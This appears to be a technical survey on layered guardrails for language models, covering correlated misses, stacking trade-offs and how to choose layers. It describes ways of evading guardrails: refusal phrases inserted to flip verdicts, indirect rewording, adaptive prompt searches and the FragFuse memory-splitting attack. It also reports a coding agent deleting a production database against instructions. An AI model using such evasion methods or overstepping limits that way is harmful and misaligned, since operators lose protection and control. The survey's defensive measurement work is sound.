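Output guardrails check the response, so they don't depend on how the user worded the request. But they can take a shortcut of their own by learning to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is safe, even if harmful content comes with it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this shortcut to training data. In WildGuardMix, which was used to train WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals to harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In the data used to train GuardReasoner, only 0.58% of refusals to harmful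 prompts are labeled "harmful".

Feng and colleagues tested nine guardrails by inserting a short refusal phrase into harmful responses. They tried three phrases and counted how often at least one changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they inserted three sentences that weren't refusals. These are the results for five of the guardrails, with the inserted text at the start of the response.

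| Output guardrail | Verdicts changed by refusal phrases | Verdicts changed by other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the harmful responses, including those that the guardrail had already missed. WildGuard caught only 67% of them before the change, so the refusal phrases made it miss more than half of the responses it had caught. The phrases also caused misses when they appeared in the middle or at the end of a response.

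The two Nemotron guardrails were trained on data from Aegis 2.0, which added 5,200 safe responses that explain, redirect or offer other help as well as refusing. This is probably why refusal phrases affected these guardrails little more than other sentences did. But the guardrails also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

Zhang and colleagues found that some responses refuse and then partly answer. The built-in refusal has partly failed in these responses, and its leftover wording may lead the output guardrail to pass the harmful part. Feng and colleagues inserted such wording themselves, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice.

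They also found that switching off a small share of a guardrail's internal components reduced the share of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% on average across seven guardrails, with almost no loss of F1 on ordinary responses.

### Whether indirect requests are milder or ambiguous

Karne tested whether indirect requests are simply milder ones, which a model would be right to answer and a guardrail right to let through. Two automated graders compared each answer with the original request, ignoring the softer wording that had produced it. For 297 of the 344 requests that the model answered only in softer wording, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two human annotators checked a sample of 200 answers. One judged 194 of them usable as answers to the original request, and the other rated 198 and judged all of them usable.

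Leaving out the other 47 requests would barely change the result for Llama Guard 3. It missed 321 of the 344, so it must have missed at least 274 of the remaining 297, or 92%. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard missed at least 36% of them.

Severity could still explain some of the gap within each wording, because the requests the model answers may be less serious than those it refuses. Karne checked this by splitting the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, with the four text guardrails pooled, refused requests were 1.13 to 1.88 times as likely to be blocked as answered ones. This result makes severity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because requests within a category can still differ in severity.

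Ambiguity is harder to rule out. Karne's annotators saw the three versions of each request side by side, so they may have recognised the aim of the indirect version from the blunt one. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) is a better test, though not an independent one, because Karne is an author of both papers. Karne and Balaji gave a simulated robot ordinary kitchen tasks, each with a reason for doing it. The reason was either harmless or harmful, and the harmful reasons were written at the same three levels of explicitness. Two annotators who didn't know the level saw harmful intent in 82% of the indirect instructions, but Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged at most 6% of them.

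Karne and Balaji conclude that the guardrails are mostly at fault. But the annotators also saw harmful intent in 10% of the harmless instructions, while the guardrails used thresholds at which they flagged only 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts. It is fairer to compare them at thresholds where the guardrails flagged about 10% of harmless robot instructions. At those thresholds, the robot carried out the task without a flag in 13% of the indirect runs with WildGuard, 33% with Qwen3Guard and 62% with Llama Guard 3.

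The annotators missed 18% of the indirect instructions, so WildGuard does about as well as people when it is allowed as many false alarms as they raise. The other two guardrails still do much worse, so ambiguity can't explain all of their misses. The study is small, with 51 harmful reasons and five tasks, and the 10% threshold is based on seven harmless instructions.

### Shared training data and definitions of harm

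Shared training data could also cause guardrails and models to miss the same requests. Developers often use safety-trained models to write the safe responses in a guardrail's training set, as Feng and colleagues point out, so the guardrail learns from refusals much like those of the model it will protect. Karne's probes and Latent Guard were also built from prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset that supplied WildGuard's training data, so their similar failures are not four independent pieces of evidence.

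This explanation is compatible with Karne's. If most of the harmful examples in training are bluntly worded, both layers can learn to rely on blunt wording. Retraining Qwen3Guard on all three wordings closed most of the gap, which also suggests that the training data is part of the cause. The steering test can't confirm or rule this out, because it shows what Qwen3Guard responds to, not how it learned to do so.

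The two layers could also share a definition of harm that leaves out some subjects. If a model and a guardrail both permit copyright infringement, for example, both will miss requests for it, however bluntly the user asks. But a shared definition can't easily explain why rewording a request changes how the layers treat it.

Karne also ran gpt-oss-safeguard with two written policies, one modelled on Llama Guard's categories of harm and the other on WildGuard's. Of the 344 requests that the model answered only when they were worded more softly, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 with the first policy and 172 with the second. Llama Guard 3 itself missed 321. Changing the definition of harm therefore made much less difference than changing the guardrail.

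## What further guardrails add to the first

An operator whose guardrail misses too many requests can add another. The usual argument for doing so multiplies the miss rates. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one request in 1,000.

The result changes if some requests are hard for every layer. Suppose one request in ten is hard, and each layer misses 55% of the hard requests and 5% of the others, so it still misses 10% overall. Suppose also that the layers miss requests independently within each group. The table shows how many of 1,000 harmful requests get past every layer.

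| Number of layers | All requests equally hard | One request in ten hard | Share of remaining requests that the last layer catches, with hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 10 | 32.5 | 68% |
| 3 | 1 | 16.8 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 45% |

With three layers, nearly 17 requests get through instead of one. Two layers already stop almost all the easy requests, so the third and fourth mostly receive hard ones, of which they catch only 45%. If some requests get past every layer every time, more layers of the same kind won't stop them.

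A target model with built-in refusals is the first layer, so the first guardrail is in the second row of the table and a second guardrail is in the third.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Reliability engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. They wanted to run several separately written programs side by side, so that a fault in one wouldn't bring down the whole system. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models why such programs fail together even if the programmers never communicate.

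In their model, each input *x* has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program written for the task will fail on it. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the system will receive gives

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty between inputs, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Separately written programs then fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, the average is 0.1 and the variance is 0.0225, so two layers both miss 0.01 + 0.0225 = 3.25% of requests, which is the 32.5 in the table.

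Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B. An input can then be hard for one method and easy for the other:

P(both fail) = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easier for B, and the pair then misses fewer inputs than it would if the layers failed independently. Suppose the second layer in the example misses only 1% of the requests that are hard for the first, and 11% of the rest. It still misses 10% overall, but the two layers together miss 0.55% of requests, about half the rate expected under independence.

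For two finished guardrails whose verdicts don't vary, each θ is 0 or 1, and the formula has the same form as the two-layer one for a guardrail and a target model. Indirect wording makes the covariance positive because it raises the difficulty for most guardrails at once.

### More guardrails at the same false positive rate

A stack usually blocks a request if any of its guardrails does, so an added guardrail can catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. Lowering the score at which the existing guardrail blocks a request has the same two effects. A fair comparison therefore sets the stack and the single guardrail to the same false positive rate.

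Karne made this comparison on the 344 requests that Gemma-4-31B-IT refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. The best single guardrail was gpt-oss-safeguard, and the best pair combined it with WildGuard.

| System | False positive rate | Leaks, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| With WildGuard, each at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
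| With WildGuard, both thresholds tightened | 1% | 163 |
| With WildGuard, blocking on the average of their scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven guardrails | 1% | 184 |

Adding WildGuard to gpt-oss-safeguard without changing the thresholds cuts leaks from 153 to 108. Loosening gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to match the pair's false positive rate cuts them to 116 without WildGuard. At that rate, WildGuard prevents only eight more leaks, and gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts vary enough between runs to make a difference of eight uncertain.

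Karne had to tighten both thresholds to bring the pair back to a 1% false positive rate. Leaks rose to 163, more than gpt-oss-safeguard allowed alone. No other pair that blocked on either guardrail's verdict did better, and all seven guardrails together leaked 184. Each added guardrail uses up part of the false positive budget, so the others have to run at stricter thresholds.

Karne also calculated how many leaks each pair would have if its two guardrails missed requests independently. Fifteen of the 21 pairs leaked more than that. Most of the differences are small. The largest is for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which leaked 203 requests, compared with a predicted 180. The prediction falls outside the 95% interval for the pair's leaks in only four of the fifteen pairs. Every pair that included gpt-oss-safeguard came within three leaks of the prediction, except the one with WildGuard.

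Stacking therefore helps so little mainly because these 344 requests are hard for all the guardrails, which individually miss between 44% and 93% of them. Correlation within this set matters less, since even independent layers would let many requests through at such high miss rates.

Averaging the scores worked better for the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, cutting leaks to 133. Karne ranked each guardrail's score against its scores for ordinary prompts, then blocked requests with a high average rank. This can stop a request that scores fairly high on both guardrails but doesn't exceed either threshold. No other averaged pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging gpt-oss-safeguard with Llama Guard 3 raised leaks to 305, because Llama Guard's low scores for these requests pulled down the average.

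### Testing layers separately and together

Karne fixed the requests in advance, but Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used automated attacks that adapt to each layer. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B: two filters for unusual text, a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, two linear probes, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a defence that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt. A search program attacked each safeguard separately, combining framing sentences to find a prompt that would get an answer to each of 100 harmful requests. The researchers repeated the procedure three times.

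They measured overlap with φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 1 if attacks on two safeguards succeed for exactly the same requests, and 0 if success against one is unrelated to success against the other. For the 15 pairs that didn't include the classifier, φ ran from 0.49 to 0.65. These values aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because two runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards agreed about as closely, with a φ of 0.62. No pair exceeded that baseline by more than 0.03, and the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.09.

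Some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average φ fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee's variance term describes the same effect, but here much of the variation comes from the target model and the test set rather than the safeguards.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the safeguards aren't independent, but that the experiment can't show whether this is because their mechanisms are similar. They had expected the shared target model to explain the overlap. Testing that would require changing the target model while keeping the safeguards the same.

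The classifier had a φ of only 0.01 to 0.11 with the other safeguards, but this is poor evidence of independence because it let through just 3% of attacks, too few to measure a correlation. The method therefore works best on weak safeguards, which operators have the least reason to install.

These results replace those in an earlier version of the study, *Layered LLM defenses as an ensemble*, which Karne cites as evidence that layers can fail together. That version described safeguards as failing on the same inputs, although the attack had produced a different prompt for each safeguard. Some searches also shared random choices, which could make two safeguards look more alike than they were.

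In a deployed system, every layer faces the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran all the safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. One of the text filters and one of the probes blocked none of them, which the researchers could see because the undefended model gave the same results. The two safeguards therefore had a φ of 1 with each other, a value that would normally suggest identical weaknesses.

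In a repeat of this test on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more than Vicuna, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Its results still had a φ of 0.965 with those of the undefended model, so nearly all its blocks were redundant.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards as a single system. Because the classifier provided most of the protection, they also tested the other six safeguards without it. These are the results on Vicuna.

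| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Best of the six safeguards alone | 65% |
| All six, predicted from the separate attacks | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |

The prediction counts a request as answered only if the separate attacks on all six safeguards succeeded. It already allows for overlap but is still ten points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could explain much of it. If two separate attacks on the bare model each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a φ of 0.62 between them, both would succeed on only 67%, even though there are no safeguards to interact. A prediction that requires six separate attacks to succeed will be lower still.

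The extra layers added little. Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled four pairs of safeguards, and none had a lower attack success rate than its better member alone. On Llama-2, the six-layer system let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 5.3% for its best member alone.

Interaction between the safeguards more convincingly explains the extra false positives. The researchers used 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, and Vicuna alone refused 8 of them. When they tested the seven safeguards one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that were answered in every separate test. The system prompt and the voting defence both change how the model responds, so their effects can combine.

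The classifier's strength also depended on the attack. In a second type of attack, a language model read the target's reply and rewrote its own prompt. This attack got past the classifier in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the sentence search, even though it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. A gain on a fixed test set therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who targets the pipeline's layers.

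### Rules alongside language models

Most layers in these two studies are neural networks or rely on one. Alotaibi and Ahmed included a simple text statistic as a contrast, but it blocked almost nothing on Vicuna, so it couldn't show whether a different kind of layer would help. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests this better.

Yang tested a rule layer and four language models on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block. The rule layer checked the text of each action against 174 patterns, and the language models, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, judged the same actions. The test had no target model and no adaptive attacker, so it measures how often the checks miss the same actions, not how much harm they prevent.

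| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts the joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

On this scale, two independent layers score 2. Haiku and Opus together score ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second model adds roughly a third of what an independent layer would.

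The checks could also send an action to a human for review. If review counts as a miss, any two of the four models are worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rule layer with one model is worth 1.9 to 2.1. The median φ is 0.43 for pairs of models and 0.01 for the rule layer with a model. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions, and it and any one of the other four models were together worth about 1.3 layers.

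Adding the rule layer to a group of three models also caught more dangerous actions than adding a fourth model did. The rule layer caught 17 to 28 that the three models had missed, depending on which three they were, while the fourth model caught 0 to 13. The comparison doesn't control for the false positive rate, so some of the rule layer's advantage could come from blocking more actions overall.

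A layer that misses different actions may still catch too few. On a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that the rules weren't designed for, the rule layer missed 46 of the 87 dangerous ones. Even if its misses were independent of the other layer's, it would let through about half of what that layer missed.

Improving a layer's score doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught none of the actions that the groups of three models had missed. Almost all the newly blocked actions were ones that all four models already caught. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

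Yang could not establish that the rule layer and the models miss actions independently. The correlations are near zero, but for most pairs the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate link. The rule layer's developers had also tuned it on one of the three sets of actions and added rules after seeing its failures on another, which probably improved its results there.

The pattern was weaker on another research group's set of risky code, where every check missed most of the examples. Pairs of checks that included the rule layer were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

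The cause of the overlap between models is uncertain too. Shared difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of it, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted reviews. A better measure of difficulty might explain more, so the remainder isn't evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Whether correlated layers are still worth adding

The same doubt applies to alignment techniques in general. A developer might train a model on human ratings, have a second model check its work, and monitor its activations, then count these as three chances to catch a problem. Human raters and the checking model can both approve work that only looks right, and training on those ratings can teach the model to produce such work. The monitor needs labelled examples, which may come from the same raters or models. A failure that these raters and models all miss could get past all three techniques. Yang cites Goel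 and colleagues, who found that models are worse at overseeing each other when they share more errors.

Layers don't have to be independent to be useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces attack success whenever it blocks something the first lets through. Haiku and Opus overlapped heavily in Yang's test, but using both still cut the number of missed actions from 59 to 29. Similarly, in experiments on separately written software, the programs often failed together, but a system that used several was still considerably more reliable than a single program.

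This reply is right about misses, but an operator also has to consider false positives. In Karne's test, adding WildGuard to gpt-oss-safeguard at a fixed false positive rate increased leaks from 153 to 163. A second layer can reduce harm if the operator accepts more false positives, but loosening the first layer's threshold may achieve nearly as much.

The independence calculation can also make people overconfident. In the example with hard requests, three layers let through 17 requests in 1,000, far fewer than the 100 that one layer lets through. But an operator who relied on the calculation and expected only 1 in 1,000 might give the model access to tools or information too dangerous for those layers to protect safely.

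## Choosing layers for a system

The counts behind a guardrail's gain also show which requests still need a defence. An operator can use them to choose a first guardrail and then each further layer:

1. List the harmful requests that the target model answers without guardrails.
2. Group them by type, such as subject, wording, language, input type or number of turns, and decide which groups matter most.
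3. Run each candidate layer on those requests and on a sample of ordinary traffic. Choose the one that blocks the most answered requests for each harmless request it blocks.
4. Install it, test the whole system again, and use the remaining leaks as the list for the next layer.

The ratio in step 3 can mislead when used alone. A layer that blocks two answered requests and no harmless ones has a perfect ratio but adds almost no protection. It is simpler to set the false positive rate the operator will accept and count how many answered requests each candidate blocks at that rate. The candidates should always include the existing guardrail at a looser threshold, since it is already installed.

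Step 4 deals with overlap, because a new layer adds protection only against attacks that the earlier ones missed. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack, the guard classifier provided most of the protection. Five of the other six safeguards, each tested alone, left attack success on Vicuna between 72% and 75%, which is within the margin of error of no defence. One of those five, a filter for improbable text, stopped every prompt with a machine-optimised suffix. But the classifier also reduced attack success on those prompts to zero, so an operator who already had the classifier would have little reason to add the filter.

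An operator who chooses one layer at a time can miss a good combination. If there are only a few candidates, the operator can store every guardrail's scores and test all the pairs.

### A comparison of two guardrails

Suppose an operator runs Gemma-4-31B-IT and has to choose between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The counts below pool Karne's three wordings, as before.

| | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
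|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts blocked | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful versions blocked, of 1,941 | about 1,475 (76%) | about 1,352 (70%) |
| Answered versions blocked, of 423 | about 146 (35%) | about 220 (52%) |

Qwen3Guard has the higher block rate, but gpt-oss-safeguard prevents about 74 more harmful answers. On a service with a million requests a month, including 1,000 harmful ones with the same mix of wordings, the model alone would give about 218 harmful answers. Qwen3Guard would prevent about 75 of them and gpt-oss-safeguard about 113. Each would also block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 130 per harmful answer prevented for Qwen3Guard and 90 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

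gpt-oss-safeguard is therefore the better choice if both guardrails cost the same. But it costs more to run, because it has 120 billion parameters to Qwen3Guard's 8 billion and generates reasoning before its verdict. If the difference came to $3,800 a month, the operator would pay $100 for each additional harmful answer prevented. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm the answers could do, which is far more for answers about weapons than for song lyrics.

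The better guardrail can depend on how users word their requests. Gpt-oss-safeguard leads overall because of its results on indirect wording. On direct wording, Qwen3Guard blocks 69% of the requests the model answered, compared with 39% for gpt-oss-safeguard, so Qwen3Guard is the better choice for a service whose users mostly ask directly. An operator who can test more guardrails could also try WildGuard, which matches gpt-oss-safeguard's overall gain without the reasoning step.

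### Training on requests the model answers

An operator can also improve a guardrail by training it on the kind of request that gets past the model. Karne did this with Qwen3Guard, training it on 450 of the 647 requests and keeping the other 197 for testing. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guardrail blocked 1% of ordinary prompts.

The table gives averages over three training runs. The answered requests are the 105 held-back requests that Gemma-4-31B-IT answered when they were worded indirectly, so that column shows the relative defence gain. The last column is only a block rate, averaged over 24 other sets of harmful prompts, because Karne didn't run the target model on them.

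| Training data | Answered requests blocked | Harmless indirect prompts blocked | Harmless XSTest prompts blocked | Other harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3Guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
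| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Every version except the original was also trained on harmless prompts. When only the harmful requests were written in three wordings, the guardrail learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. It caught 98% of the answered requests but also blocked 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same three wordings reduced the share blocked to 1.1% and left the gain at 89% (95% interval 83% to 94%).

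A language model wrote the indirect versions, so the guardrail may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. This could explain some of the 98% result, where only the harmful examples included rewritten text. It is less of a problem for the 89% result, where both the harmful and harmless examples included text rewritten by the same model.

Developers often try to reduce false positives with "hard negatives", which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a set built to expose excessive refusals, but this made the guardrail worse. OR-Bench prompts touch on harmful subjects in the same indirect language that people use in persuasive requests and many jailbreaks. Because these examples were all labeled "safe", the guardrail learned to treat that style as safe even when the request was harmful.

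When Karne added OR-Bench to the harmful requests in their original wording, the gain fell from 42% to 4%. With three wordings of both the harmful and the harmless requests also in the training data, the gain on held-back requests stayed at 91%, but the block rate on the 24 other sets fell back to that of the original guardrail. On the persuasion prompts in those sets, it fell from 36% to 4%. A developer who tested only on held-back requests would have missed this drop in the block rate.

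The guardrail still wrongly flagged some harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Its training data had contained such words mostly in harmful examples. For the last version in the table, Karne added 450 harmless requests containing these words, each in three wordings, and penalised the guardrail for changing its original scores on harmless text. These changes roughly halved the false positives on XSTest but cut the block rate on persuasion prompts from 36% to 23%.

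Loosening the threshold could not have achieved the same gain. The original Qwen3Guard caught only 68% of the answered requests even when it blocked 10% of ordinary prompts.

The method also worked on Llama Guard 3, where the gain rose from 5% to 99% with harmful rewrites alone and to 91% with rewrites on both sides. But the second version blocked 30% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and still blocked 13% with the extra examples and the penalty. An operator such as a news archive or a crime writers' forum, whose users often ask about violence for good reasons, might reject it for blocking too many harmless prompts.

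### Giving a layer information the model doesn't use

An input guardrail often receives the same text as the model, so the same wording can mislead both. An output guardrail checks the finished response, which provides new evidence. If the response contains a synthesis route, it hardly matters how innocently the user asked. In Anthropic's test of Constitutional Classifiers, adding the output classifier cut attack success from 2% to 0.5%.

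Checking the response can also prevent false refusals. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Li and Zhan that a guardrail that checks only the prompt has to treat any ambiguous request as harmful. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study, Jev gave the question "What is suicide?" a harm score of 0.59, high enough for the input filter to block it. The model's answer scored 0.03, so the version with an output check let the answer through.

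An output guardrail should receive the request as well as the response. Jev's output check received only the response, and a manual review found that six of the 13 responses the check blocked were safe.

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several messages, so that no single message looks dangerous. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes an attack called FragFuse that splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless content in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated three guardrails that use language models to control what agents may do. A layer that checks the whole session and the agent's memory has a chance of reassembling the instruction.

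Account history could reveal still more, such as a user who rewords a refused request fifty times. The argument for using it is based more on this kind of reasoning than on published measurements. An operator can test it by replaying whole account histories with and without the extra layer and counting the harmful answers that get through.

### Covering every type of input

An operator can't use a guardrail's gain on text to estimate its gain on images, audio or files that it can't read. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two text-only guardrails missed every harmful request sent as an image and blocked none of 200 harmless image requests. Their output was the same whatever the image contained, so no threshold could separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

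GuardReasoner-VL, a guardrail that reads both text and images, cut the success rate of harmful image requests on Pixtral-12B from 60% to 2%, a 97% reduction. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it cut the rate from 6% to zero. For the same set of requests, the guardrail therefore prevents about ten times as many harmful answers for an operator who runs Pixtral.

Wider coverage also causes false refusals in a channel that had none. Zhang and colleagues found that false positive rates differed by a factor of six between their two sets of harmless requests, so the operator should measure the rate on images that real users send.

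### Fixed rules for an agent's actions

When an agent can use tools, a layer can check the agent's actions instead of the conversation. Baracaldo recommends fixed rules wherever the operator can state a policy precisely, such as "this agent may not delete production data". The rules run in ordinary code that every tool call has to pass through, so they still apply if a persuasive prompt changes what the agent tries to do.

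Many developers put such policies in the prompt instead, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement because the model may not comply. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after it was clearly told not to change anything. An access rule on the database would have stopped the deletion even though the model ignored the instruction.

Baracaldo offers a framework and examples but doesn't measure the gain. Yang's test is better evidence that rules add something different, because the rule layer caught dangerous actions that three language models had all missed. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Deep and colleagues in which an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but did not break rule-based output filtering.

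Rules only work for policies that code can check. "Never send email outside the company" is easy to enforce, but rules can't reliably detect manipulation in a permitted email. Rules can also conflict. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to send email but has to alert an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm.

### False refusals, delay and computing cost

False refusals accumulate across layers even when the layers catch the same harmful requests, so adding a second guardrail can nearly double the false refusal rate. Karne paired guardrails that each blocked 1% of ordinary prompts and left their thresholds unchanged. The pairs blocked 1.5% to 1.9% of ordinary prompts, close to the 2% expected if the two guardrails never blocked the same prompt.

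The Jev study shows the same effect between a guardrail and a model. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which contain alarming words. The model alone was recorded as refusing three, but one was a labelling error. When Jev filtered the input, it blocked 24 prompts and the model still refused three, so total refusals rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. Ordinary traffic contains fewer harmless prompts with alarming words, so the rate there would probably be lower.

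The version with a selective output check refused only 10 of the 250 harmless prompts, but the check itself was a poor trade-off because it blocked six answers to harmless prompts and only seven to harmful ones. Raising the simple input filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 also gave 10 false refusals, and about 33 of the 720 harmful prompts got an answer, compared with 40 in the version with the output check.

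Tuning the thresholds of the system with the output check brought that down to about 28. But the advantage disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. Small sets of harmless prompts also make the false refusal rate hard to control. The thresholds kept it within a 10% limit on the prompts used to choose them, but it was 14% on the rest.

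False refusals can become a security problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't get a harmful answer may still be able to make the system refuse ordinary requests.

Guardrails differ far more in delay than in most accuracy scores. In tests from 2025, Kumar and colleagues measured delays of 0.04 to 0.08 seconds for small classifiers, about 1 to 1.5 seconds for Llama Guard, and more than 8 seconds for some large models that reasoned step by step. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and included its own in the comparison. Newer hardware and models will have changed the figures, but the order is likely to hold because a guardrail that writes out its reasoning has to generate many more tokens.

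An operator can reduce the delay by running the input guardrail while the model begins its answer. Blocking a request then no longer saves a full model call, but that saving is usually small. If the guardrail blocks 1% of traffic, skipping those calls saves more compute than the guardrail uses only if each check takes less than 1% of the compute of a typical model call. A probe might use that little, but a separate language model rarely will.

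### When to keep a redundant layer

A layer that adds little today may add more if the target model changes. Karne's test on two target models gives some idea of how much. The table, calculated from the published leaks, covers requests that each model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

| Guardrail | Harmful answers prevented with Gemma-4-31B-IT, of 344 | Harmful answers prevented with Qwen3-32B, of 470 |
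|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 23 (7%) | 48 (10%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 99 (29%) | 177 (38%) |
| WildGuard | 167 (49%) | 241 (51%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 191 (56%) | 275 (59%) |

With the same guardrails and thresholds, some blocks that were redundant with Gemma prevented harm with Qwen3-32B, which answers more of the requests. But Llama Guard 3 still let about 90% of them through, so a redundant layer is not necessarily a good backup.

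An operator who wants to keep a redundant layer as a reserve should test it with a weaker model. This could be the model that may replace the current one, a copy fine-tuned as customers are likely to do it, or a version without safety training if the developer has one. The tester sends the weaker model the same harmful requests, finds those that it answers but the current model refuses, and counts how many of them the guardrail blocks. If the guardrail blocks most of them, it is a useful reserve. If it blocks few, its redundant blocks mostly cover requests that the model is likely to keep refusing.

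When the model is replaced, the tester can reuse the stored verdicts of a text guardrail that reads only the request, and run only the new model. Output guardrails have to check the new responses, and probes need new activations and probably new training. Alotaibi and Ahmed's text filters and guard classifier had the same block rates on Vicuna and Llama-2, but one probe went from blocking none of the fluent attack prompts to blocking 49%. Jailbreaks need a separate test because they change the text of the request.

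A redundant layer is also worth keeping because it is easier to monitor and change than the model. The operator can log each block, see which rule or classifier caused it, and look for repeated attempts. In the design Baracaldo recommends, policies are stored separately, so the operator can update them without changing the application. A trained guardrail takes longer to change than these policies, but far less time than a large target model. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard in 338 to 675 steps for the versions in the table.

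The layer can sometimes provide these benefits without blocking anything. An operator can run it in logging mode, where it records verdicts but lets requests through, and turn on blocking if the model changes or a new attack appears. Logging mode avoids the false refusals, but running the layer still takes compute.

### What to ask for, and when to measure again

A buyer should ask for results with the target model they intend to run, or test it themselves. An auditor also needs the stored requests, responses and verdicts, so that someone else can repeat the calculation. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, should rely on tests of the complete system and not on miss rates multiplied together. A useful report includes:

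- the version of the target model, its system prompt and temperature, and the number of responses per request
- the number of harmful requests the model answered alone and with the guardrail, with an interval for the gain
- the rule for deciding that a response is harmful, and how often human reviewers agreed with it
- separate counts of guardrail blocks and model refusals
- the gain for each type of request, including indirect wording and conversations with several turns
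- the exact text, images, responses and history that each layer received, and any input type that no layer can read
- the false positive rate of the whole stack, on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects
- results against attackers who had time to adapt to the complete system
- the gain on a weaker target, if the operator keeps a layer as a reserve
- the delay and computing cost per request

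Testing each layer separately can understate the whole stack's false positive rate, as it did for Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, so it is worth measuring that rate directly.

The operator should repeat the relevant part of the test whenever the system or its use changes.
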